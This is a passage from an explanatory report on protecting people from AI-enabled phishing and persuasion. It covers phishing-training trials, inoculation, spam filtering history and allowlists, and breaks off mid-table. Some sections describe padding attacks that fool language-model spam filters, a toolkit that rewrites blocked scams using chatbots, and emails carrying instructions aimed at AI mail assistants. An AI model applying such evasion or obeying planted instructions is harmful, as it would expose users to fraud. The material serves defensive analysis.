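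Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and reports a similar trend. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that such findings depend heavily on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models, and that the apparent monoculture almost disappears under some reasonable assumptions. Two models may both get a question wrong because they share a flaw, or just because the question is hard.

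The maker of a shared model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but central updates can also spread mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports and other places. It affected 8.5 million devices, which *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts at less than 1% of all Windows machines. A guardian assistant used by millions of people would carry the same risk.

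## Training people to resist: the evidence from phishing

Training is the closest human equivalent of a software patch, and many employers run the closest equivalent of a red-team test by sending their staff fake phishing emails. Clicks are easy to count, and companies have run these exercises on tens of thousands of people, so phishing offers the best evidence on whether training can make people harder to deceive.

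Suppose Ana's employer runs such an exercise and emails her about a change to the holiday policy, with a link to the new rules. Nothing happens unless she clicks the link, which opens a page explaining that the email was a test and pointing out what should have made her suspicious. This is *embedded training*, a lesson given during ordinary work, straight after the mistake. Early laboratory studies found that it worked well, but their volunteers knew they were there to learn about phishing, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the material.

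### Three large trials

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on eight monthly phishing tests of 19,789 employees at a San Diego hospital system in 2023. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, employees who clicked a link in a test email saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just clicked. The fifth group saw only an error message.

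The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups with lessons than in the group without. After adjusting for the email used and other differences, the researchers estimated that the lessons reduced clicks by 9.5%. That effect is too consistent to be chance, but it is small, and a software maker would withdraw a patch that worked only one time in ten. The average includes people who had never seen a lesson because they had not yet clicked, but embedded training always has this gap, since it teaches people only after they click. In a typical month about 10% of staff clicked, but over the eight months 56% clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth.

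The hospital also required a general security course every year. Staff who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it.

An earlier trial found that lessons made employees more likely to fall for phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight fake phishing emails over 15 months to 14,733 employees of a large logistics, transport and finance company. Half the employees saw a lesson page whenever they fell for one. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The half with lessons also took more unsafe actions after clicking, such as entering a password (2,730, compared with 2,155).

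One possible reason is that some employees misunderstood the lesson. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have thought a real defence had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Training came before the test instead of after a click. About half the employees watched lectures and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest did the same plus interactive exercises. Each person then received one fake email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

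The paper's title overstates the certainty of its result. The company's legal obligations limited the untrained group to 462 people, so the true effect could be anything from a 2-point benefit to a 3.5-point harm, a range that includes the gain at the San Diego hospital. Training also seemed to help more with the most convincing emails, although fewer than 200 untrained people probably received one. Together, the three trials suggest that ordinary phishing lessons prevent few clicks at best. It remains unclear whether some lessons make people slightly more likely to click.

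### How much depends on the lure

The choice of lure made far more difference than the lesson. These are the click rates for eight of the ten lures in the hospital trial:

| Lure | No lesson | Range across the four lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
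| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Rozema and Davis rated their emails on the Phish Scale, which the US standards institute NIST developed to measure how hard a phishing email is to detect. An email is harder to detect if it has few visible mistakes and fits the recipient's work. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. AI can remove the mistakes and fit the message to anyone's job, so it makes phishing emails harder to detect.

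Failure rates depend so much on the lure that studies with no untrained group are difficult to interpret. The most encouraging recent study of this kind, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months, which the researchers attribute to the compulsory training.

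But every employee was in the programme, so nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. The researchers used 31 emails, with success rates from 0% to 36%, and the mix changed from month to month. In the hospital's untrained group, 31% clicked on the email about holiday policy and 3.4% on the one about a login problem. An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the login email in December would have recorded an 89% fall in the click rate even if nobody had learned anything. The European companies' lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when much of the staff was on holiday.

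Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again. They attribute this to the lesson, but chance alone could produce it. Each person received about ten emails, and 5.1% of all the emails succeeded. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each email and nobody learned anything, about 78% of those who failed once would not fail again.

Where researchers had a comparison, compulsory training looked no better than voluntary training, though it may still work. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that reviewed more than a dozen studies, describes a 2019 study in which a healthcare organisation required a course for everyone who had clicked on at least five of 15 fake emails. The course had no substantial effect on how often they clicked. These were the most susceptible employees, though, and others might learn more from it.

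### Why lessons do so little

The simplest explanation is that people don't read the lessons. In the hospital trial, more than half of the visits to a lesson page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the lessons.

People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who left one unfinished. This could mean that the lesson works when people pay attention, or that people who finish a security quiz were more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues leave the question open but lean slightly towards the first explanation, because people who finished a page of tips did no better than those who abandoned it, and more careful people should have done better there too. But finishing a page of tips only meant pressing a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, so it is probably a stronger sign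 of carefulness. An employer could settle the question by paying a randomly chosen group to finish the lesson.

A second explanation is that people already know what the lesson teaches. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. They counted a failure only when someone entered login details. Those who failed got a lesson page, a warning email the next morning, both, or neither. The table shows how many in each group failed again.

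| After a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email contained no advice on spotting phishing, yet it did at least as well as the lesson. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said that the lesson had taught them nothing useful. The researchers conclude that embedded training works by reminding people that phishing exists. That is plausible, but the email also threatened compulsory training after another failure, and the employee's manager received a copy. Embarrassment might explain the result just as well. The trial had no group that received only a reminder, so it can't rule this out.

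A warning at the moment of decision may help more. In the 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues put a short warning above some of the fake emails that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw the warnings clicked 1,427 times, while a group of the same size without them clicked 3,964 times. The difference probably overstates how well warnings would work in ordinary use, because the company put them only on the fake emails, so staff could learn that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails, and people might begin to ignore the warnings.

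Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of security training and also found a larger estimated effect on knowledge and attitudes than on behaviour. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by about 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or with none. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, the search for studies ended in August 2023, so the analysis leaves out the three most recent trials described here.

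If the problem is attention, training is a poor equivalent of a patch, because attention fades. In one study that Cybersecurity Dive describes, people were still better at recognising fraudulent emails four months after training, but not after six. An employer would have to keep repeating the training, which would take up everyone's time. Ho and colleagues think most organisations would do better to spend the money on technical protection, such as logins that don't work on a fake site.

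### When the click decides who gets the lesson

Most employers have no untrained group, so they try to judge their training from their own records. The obvious comparison, between people who saw the lesson and people who didn't, is misleading because only people who clicked saw it, and they were easier to fool from the start. They will probably click more often than the others next time even if the lesson helped them.

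*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with records of 19,341 staff at a large university, covering 17 fake emails sent out between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else, which wrongly suggests that the lesson doubled the risk. A standard correction, which compares each person only with their own average, errs in the other direction and suggests that a click lowers the chance of the next one by 8.8 percentage points. With only about ten emails per person, each click raises that person's average, so the remaining emails look better by comparison.

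The researchers then corrected for lasting differences between people and for the way earlier clicks determine who gets a lesson. They estimate that a click and its lesson together raise the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. At the lower figure, more than 85% of the apparent effect of past clicks comes from lasting differences between people. This method can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, because everyone at the university who clicked got a lesson. The hospital trial could separate them because it chose at random who saw a lesson.

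People who clicked and were then shown a lesson were more likely to click the next time, and Hydari and colleagues suggest this is because they landed on a friendly page, suffered no harm and concluded that clicking is safe. The effect was largest, at 11.1 points, when the next email used the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity, and smallest, at 4.1 points, when it shared none. If the lessons had taught people to recognise those cues, we would expect the reverse. Lesson pages that appealed to emotion and explained how to report an email seemed to remove most of the effect. But each page was paired with one particular fake email, so the email itself may have made the difference.

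### Reporting

An employee who reports a phishing email, rather than just ignoring it, may also protect everyone else who received it. Suppose 100 people receive the same email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.997%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, as in the hospital trial, the figure is still 99.98%, so the training barely hinders an attacker who needs only one password. But if each person has a 10% chance of reporting the email, at least one report is also nearly certain, and the company can then delete the other 99 copies.

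A report helps only if it comes soon enough. In the 2021 trial, the company gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake phishing emails arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour, and staff were still using the button at the same rate after 15 months. Just over two-thirds of the reports were accurate. In the last five months, the company used reports of real attacks to detect 252 phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Because software sorted the reports first, the security staff had to check only about one or two a day.

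Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for each of 17 fake emails. The report came first for about half, typically by half an hour, and training made no clear difference. A company that deleted reported emails automatically could therefore stop some attacks before anyone fell for them.

Reporting works best against mass mailings. If AI writes a different email for every employee, a report on one may not help the company find the others. Reporting is even harder to use against false beliefs, because someone has to notice the manipulation, which Ana failed to do for three months, and there has to be somewhere to report it. Even then, nobody can remove an argument from the minds of people who have already read it.

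### Inoculation against persuasion

Teaching people to resist persuasion differs from teaching them to spot phishing, because a persuasive message may contain no link to avoid and nothing false. The best-known method is *inoculation*, or "prebunking", which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. He showed people a weak argument against something they believed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, together with a refutation. When they later read a stronger attack on the same belief, they held on to it better than people who had read only arguments in its favour.

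Modern versions teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of particular claims. In *Bad News*, an online game by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, the player runs a fake news site and gains followers by impersonating experts and stirring up anger. Melisa Basol and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to play this game or Tetris. The *Bad News* players lowered their reliability ratings of false headlines by about 0.6 standard deviations more than the Tetris players did. The effect was much smaller outside the laboratory. When Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers became about 5% better at recognising the technique when asked a question about it within a day.

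The effect also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of *Bad News* lasted at least three months if they kept testing the players. Without the extra tests, it was no longer detectable after two months. As with phishing, much of the benefit may come from the repeated reminders.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves judgement or only makes people more suspicious. Suppose someone is shown ten false headlines and ten true ones. Before playing an inoculation game, they reject six false headlines and two true ones, and afterwards they reject eight false ones. If they still reject only two true headlines, their judgement has improved. If they now reject four, they have mostly become more suspicious, and a study that used only false headlines would miss this. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several trials of inoculation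 games and concluded that players had mainly become more suspicious. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 inoculation experiments and found that judgement improved without a general rise in suspicion. The later analysis covers more evidence, but van der Linden, who helped invent the method, was one of its authors, so an independent test would be valuable.

The phishing trials have a similar gap. A low click rate may not mean success, because employees could also achieve it by ignoring every email that appears to come from their human resources department, including genuine ones.

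Even if inoculation improves judgement, it may not help much against a persuasive AI. The games teach people to notice things like emotional language and false experts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI seemed to persuade mainly by making many factual claims quickly, and learning to spot emotional language doesn't help people check those claims.

Training people to deal with AI itself has barely begun. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) reports the trial with 151 participants mentioned earlier. Half took a three-minute lesson on two habits: thinking a problem through before consulting AI, and checking important information elsewhere. The other half took a lesson of the same length on passwords, backups and software updates. On a quiz straight afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

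The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the quiz is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation. Nobody tried to deceive the participants or tested them again later. The largest gain was on ethical questions, which Aydin marked partly by how well the answers followed the principles in the lesson. The gain on questions about recognising threats was only 4.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Similarly, the 69 studies of security training showed much clearer improvements in knowledge than in behaviour.

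### Testing people by deceiving them

A company can permit an attack on its own server, but when it sends employees fake phishing emails, it permits someone to deceive them without their consent. Defenders of these tests usually argue that employees already receive real phishing, that the tests do them little harm, and that a warning would spoil the results. But the tests can cause stress and make staff trust their employer less.

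The trials handled consent in different ways. Hospital staff knew that tests took place but not when, and the hospital assured them that failing would not affect their jobs. In the 2021 trial, the company told employees in general terms that it sent fake emails, but it didn't ask for their consent to the study or explain it to them afterwards. For the 2024 trial, a university ethics board allowed the researchers to proceed without asking for consent beforehand. They explained the study to everyone at the end and allowed 60 days to withdraw, and 14 people did. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that most people didn't mind, because by then the deception was over and withdrawing only removed a person's data.

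Penalties make the problem worse. The head of security at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied wanted harsher penalties for people who repeatedly clicked on phishing emails. But if most repeated clicking comes from lasting differences between people, these penalties would often fall on employees who are less comfortable with computers or whose jobs make them answer email in a hurry.

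Concern for staff also limits what a test can measure. Rozema and Davis left out distressing lures such as a family emergency. In the 2021 trial, the company cancelled a fake message from its chief executive because it caused too much confusion. Criminals use both kinds of lure, so the click rates in these trials may understate how well a criminal would do.

Resistance to slow manipulation is much harder to test. To find out whether Ana would trust a friendly stranger after three months, her employer would have to get someone to fake a friendship with her for that long. Telling her the truth afterwards might hurt her and make her suspicious of honest suppliers. If the test had planted a false political belief, correcting it might not fully undo the effect.

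One way around this is to ask people to agree in advance to surprise tests during the coming year. Rozema and Davis's company does something similar by making phishing tests a condition of employment, but an employee who needs the job can hardly refuse. A voluntary scheme would give people a real choice. However, those who signed up would probably be warier than those who did not, and they would know that a new friend might be a test.

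## How email spam was brought under control

Email providers got much further by filtering messages before they reached readers than training has by trying to change how readers behave. This is the example people cite most often when they argue that defenders can win a contest between learning systems.

### How far the defenders won

By security companies' counts, spam made up more than 80% of all email around 2009. By 2025 its share had fallen to 44.99%, according to Kaspersky (2026), a security company that includes scams, phishing and malicious software in its definition of spam. Spammers have therefore not given up. Filters are only part of the reason for the fall, since police and companies also shut down several of the largest networks that sent spam.

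The larger change is in how much spam people see. According to Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023), Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. These figures imply that at most about 15 million unwanted messages get through each day, or roughly two a year for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion or so users. Many users would find that hard to believe, and the true number is probably somewhat higher, because Google can't count spam that neither its filter nor its users recognised.

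An independent measurement from 2008 also suggests that the filters worked. Computer scientists in California added their own test accounts to the mailing lists of Storm, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Of the messages advertising an online pharmacy, about one in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The measurement covered only one crude campaign over a few weeks.

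The scams that still get through tend to contain little that a filter can check. In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), Google lists fake invoices with a telephone number for disputing the charge, false celebrity endorsements, and threats that include a photograph of the victim's home. Messages that contain no link or attachment and only ask for a reply made up 18% of identified malicious emails in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*.

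### How a filter learns

The first filters used rules that people wrote by hand. The programmer Paul Graham found that blocking every email containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. The alternative was to let the filter work out its own rules from examples. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, tested this in 1998, and Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, made it popular. His version works like this:

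1. Collect several thousand spam messages and several thousand legitimate ones.
2. For each word, compare how often it occurs in the two collections, and work out the probability that a message containing it is spam.
3. When a new message arrives, pick the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 50%.
4. Combine them into one probability, and block the message if it is above 90%.
5. When the user deletes a message as spam, add it to the spam collection and update the counts.

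Three words from Graham's own mail are enough to show the fourth step:

| Word | Probability of spam | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
| promotion | 99% | 99 to 1 |
| valuable | 82% | 4.67 to 1 |
| sorry | 8% | 0.09 to 1 |

For word probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the combined probability is:

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ / (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃))

This is the same as multiplying the odds. A message with all three words has odds of about 41 to 1 of being spam, or a 98% probability, so Graham's filter would block it even though the word "sorry" counts in its favour.

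The method is called *naive Bayes*. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, and the method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. Words like "free" and "money" often occur together, so the filter counts some evidence twice and its probabilities come out too extreme, but it still sorts messages well. Graham's formula also assumes that half of all mail is spam, and the same assumption would be badly wrong in a filter meant to detect something rare.

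The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%, which makes sense if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as seeing a junk one. Their filter would have let the example through.

They also gave their filter facts about each message besides its words, such as the type of address it came from and whether it arrived at night. With words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of junk in a test and wrongly blocked 6.6% of legitimate mail. With the extra facts and some typical phrases, it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail. It did worse in real use, catching 36 of 45 junk messages in one user's mail over a week and wrongly blocking three of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was spam that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". Graham reported that his filter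 missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand and blocked no legitimate mail, though he tested it only on his own mail.

### Misspelling, pictures and padding

MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes how spammers got around the early rules with spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". These spellings get past a fixed list of words, but they make spam easier to catch for a filter that learns. Some legitimate emails mention Viagra, but practically none contain "V1agra", so the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

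Spammers also put their text into images to get past filters that checked only text. Providers responded by using software to extract text from images and by recognising images they had seen before. The trick has returned with QR codes, which hide a link in an image. Kaspersky notes that QR codes also help attackers by moving the victim from a company computer to a less protected phone.

Padding a message with innocent words is a more serious attack because those words lower the calculated odds that the message is spam. In Graham's mail, "describe" had a spam probability of 1%. Adding it to the example lowers the odds from 41 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%, and the message gets through. But the spammer has to guess which words are innocent for a particular reader. Graham wrote about programming, so the language name "Lisp" worked almost like a password to his inbox, while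 for most people it would have made no difference.

Newer filters are also vulnerable to padding. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on the language models GPT-2 and BERT, which classified about 98–99% of ordinary messages correctly. Placing certain innocent words at the very beginning of spam messages could make the filters miss all of them. The trick worked less well when the words came later. Both models are old and small, but a Russian news report, *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, 2026), describes a recent case from the security company Barracuda in which padding fooled an AI mail filter. Attackers fully control the text of their messages, so providers began to rely on evidence that attackers control less.

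### Judging the sender

A provider can refuse mail from a computer with a bad record before reading it. The 2008 researchers compared about 41,000 of Storm's hijacked computers with a public blocklist of machines known to send spam. The list included 81% of them at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. Receiving servers accepted only about a quarter of Storm's pharmacy messages, partly because of such lists and partly because many addresses didn't exist.

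A record is only useful if it belongs to the right sender, and email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards deal with this:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain has published.
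- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain that passed one of these tests matches the address the reader sees, and tells the receiver what to do if it doesn't.

These standards prove where a message came from, but they don't show that it is honest. If Ana's supplier uses all three, a fraudster can no longer send mail from the supplier's exact address. The fraudster can still register a domain with a similar name and pass every check, but the new domain will have no good record to rely on, and any complaints will count against it.

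User complaints are the other evidence that a spammer can't easily fake. Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, which would make it harder for spammers to write one message that gets past them all. Large providers also pool their users' reports, so a few people who press the spam button protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the message. In 2024 Google added a language model trained on spam and phishing. Wen says the model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user reports each day.

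In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo introduced rules based on this evidence for anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to their users. These senders must use all three standards, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, according to EmailCloud's *2024*. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and 265 billion fewer over the year, as quoted in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Many senders will have started to authenticate the same mail, so spam did not necessarily fall by 265 billion messages.

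A better sign is that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before, though Google had also introduced its new AI filters by then. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that Microsoft has enforced its own version of the bulk sender rules since May 2025, and that Gmail has rejected more mail that breaks its rules since November 2025.

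### What spam earned

Filters don't have to catch all spam if they catch enough to make it unprofitable. To find out how much spam earned, the researchers who studied Storm ran some of the computers that relayed the botnet's orders. They changed the links in the outgoing spam to lead to a copy of the pharmacy's website, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. The botnet would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway.

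Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send about 348 million of these messages. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase for every 12 million messages. The purchases would have brought in $2,732, about $8 per million messages. Renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million, so anyone who paid that price would have lost most of their money. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably using their own network to sell the drugs themselves. They estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam at the same rate.

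With margins like these, a better filter can greatly reduce spammers' profits. If it halves the number of messages that reach inboxes, revenue falls to about $4 per million messages sent, while the cost of sending stays the same. Graham had predicted that good filters would eventually make spammers stop. He was partly right, but sending is so cheap that spam can still be profitable with a tiny response rate.

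Much the same team later looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They bought goods that spam advertised, mostly drugs, software and fake watches, and traced 76 of the payments to just 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. A spammer who loses a web address can buy another for less than a dollar, but opening an account with a new bank takes days or weeks. Over the next four months, the researchers saw only one new bank.

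They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks, which would cut off the money without anyone having to recognise spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from large setbacks before. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts also recovered after researchers helped Twitter detect the accounts. At first, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought arrived already suspended, but two weeks later the figure was 50%.

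### Spam written by AI

Hao, Tran and colleagues estimated in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025) that by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages. They ran AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails, and used emails from before ChatGPT to check how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI. Attackers mostly used AI to polish their language and produce many versions of the same message. They also seemed to be testing which versions got past filters and attracted clicks, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

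Filters have coped fairly well with AI-written spam so far. Better wording doesn't improve a spammer's sending record. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, who worked on the study, sees little reason to worry while AI-written spam remains text. The study included only emails that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how many got through. But the number of phishing websites barely rose, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, according to the industry group APWG.

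Spam filters are showing some signs of strain. Detectors that are nearly perfect on their training data do much worse on new sets of AI-written phishing emails. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a criminal toolkit that tests messages against filters and automatically rewrites those that fail. In *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox* (Kafasis, 2026), the software developer Paul Kafasis complains that he now gets dozens of AI-written pitches a day, though until recently his paid filter let through almost nothing unwanted. A long, well-written email used to be worth a look because someone had put effort into it. His is only one inbox, but many of these messages are hard to tell from real business enquiries, which makes them close to what a filter for persuasion would have to judge.

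### Whether persuasion can be filtered the same way

Email gave the defenders several advantages:

- Nearly all of a person's mail passes through one provider, which can filter it there.
- Readers label spam quickly and in huge numbers.
- Spammers need volume, which is easy to notice.
- One missed message usually costs the reader a few seconds.
- The provider can update the filter while the reader stays the same.

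AI persuasion sometimes passes through a central place too. A company that runs a chatbot can check every conversation for manipulation, but it would be policing its own product and may profit from the manipulation it finds. But in an encrypted messaging app, no one between the sender and the recipient can read the messages. Kaspersky reports that scammers already use email to lure people into messaging apps and phone calls, which email filters can't check.

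Labels are a much bigger problem. Even for spam they are partly subjective and depend on the recipient, as Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray point out in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). Graham saw this as an advantage, because each user's spam button could define spam for that user. This works for spam because people know whether they wanted a message, but someone who has been manipulated usually did want it. For three months, Ana would have marked the friendly supplier's emails as welcome, and her filter would have learned to let in more like them. Political arguments may have no correct label, and people could use the button against honest opponents.

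An attacker who persuades people one at a time also needs far less volume. Storm sent 12 million messages per sale. In the profit model by Heiding and colleagues, about one in 80 AI-written spear-phishing emails brings in a payment, although that assumes a click rate measured on people who were expecting email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found a smaller but still large advantage. Among its 7,700 participants, personalised emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. A fraudster with 80 targets stays far below the 5,000 messages a day at which the bulk-sender rules begin. Someone who wants to sway an election still needs volume, and running thousands of accounts could expose them even if no two accounts post the same message.

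A filter that misses one message in a thousand is excellent when a miss wastes a few seconds, but much less reassuring when a miss can cost millions, as at Arup. Harm from persuasion also tends to come late. A spam filter can learn from a complaint within minutes and stop the rest of the mailing, while Ana would complain only after three months, when the money was gone.

Updating the filter is the spam defence that transfers best to protecting beliefs, because people can't be patched. In November 2026, Touil reported in *Microsoft* (2026) that in four weeks the company's filter had caught almost 10,000 emails containing instructions aimed at AI assistants that read mail, and that it now quarantines them. None of the recipients had to learn what such an attack looks like. An updated filter can, within days, stop any trick it can recognise, even if people would take years to learn to resist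 it. Attackers can update their messages just as quickly, but only the email provider can see how millions of other people reacted to the same sender. A filter judging a private conversation with a new friend would have little information beyond the conversation itself.

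## Approved sources versus detecting manipulation

When a message's content reveals little, a filter can still check who sent it. Spam filters mostly rely on *detection*, which means blocking whatever looks bad and delivering the rest. Ana's company could instead use an *allowlist*, a list of approved sources or programs, and deliver only email from senders it has already checked. Security engineers call the rule of blocking everything not on the list *default denial*. An allowlist stops unfamiliar attacks that a detector can miss, but it also stops an honest new supplier who writes for the first time.

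### Approved programs on sensitive machines

Governments recommend allowlists for the programs that a computer may run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* rates defences on a five-step scale from "limited" to "essential". (The Directorate is Australia's agency for electronic intelligence and computer security.)

| Defence | Effectiveness | Resistance from users | Cost to set up | Cost to maintain |
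|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of programs | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Antivirus software that recognises known malicious programs | Limited | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings come from the agency's experience of break-ins and test attacks, not from controlled trials. The agency reasons that attackers can always write a new malicious program, so a list of known ones is always out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate (2010) applies the same reasoning to email attachments in more detailed guidance, last updated in 2017. It advises companies to admit only the file types they need, because nobody can list every dangerous type.

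Allowlists are easiest to maintain on machines that do very little. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a public kiosk that only runs a web browser. The guide strongly recommends allowlists for high-risk machines, where security matters more than convenience. It describes them as generally unworkable for home computers, which nobody manages centrally. Even a well-run organisation needs trained staff to maintain the list, and mistakes can stop people from using programs they need for work.

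How much upkeep the list needs depends on how it identifies programs. The most exact way is a cryptographic hash, a number calculated from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. But every update then needs a new entry before it can run. Approving everything from a trusted publisher takes much less work, but it lets in the publisher's old versions with known flaws. Anyone making a list of approved reading would face the same choice, because approving articles one at a time would never end, and approving a whole newspaper would also let in its mistakes.

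Attackers can also misuse approved programs, such as Windows' built-in administrative tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2011, updated 2023) therefore tells organisations to block a list of commonly misused Microsoft programs, review their rules at least once a year and keep their antivirus software, so in practice an allowlist supplements detection.

Many organisations struggle with this work. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 48% of the government bodies surveyed reached the second of three levels for program allowlists in 2024–25. The figure was 57% two years earlier, then fell to 36% after the agency tightened its requirements. Bodies below the second level may still have an allowlist, but most don't meet the standard the government requires of its main departments.

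### Rare attacks and false alarms

The strongest argument against relying on detection is that when manipulation is rare, most of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 99% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one message in 1,000 is manipulative. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 99 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

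If *b* is the share of messages that are manipulative, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest messages that it wrongly flags:

share of alarms that are right = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

| Manipulative messages | Alarms that are right |
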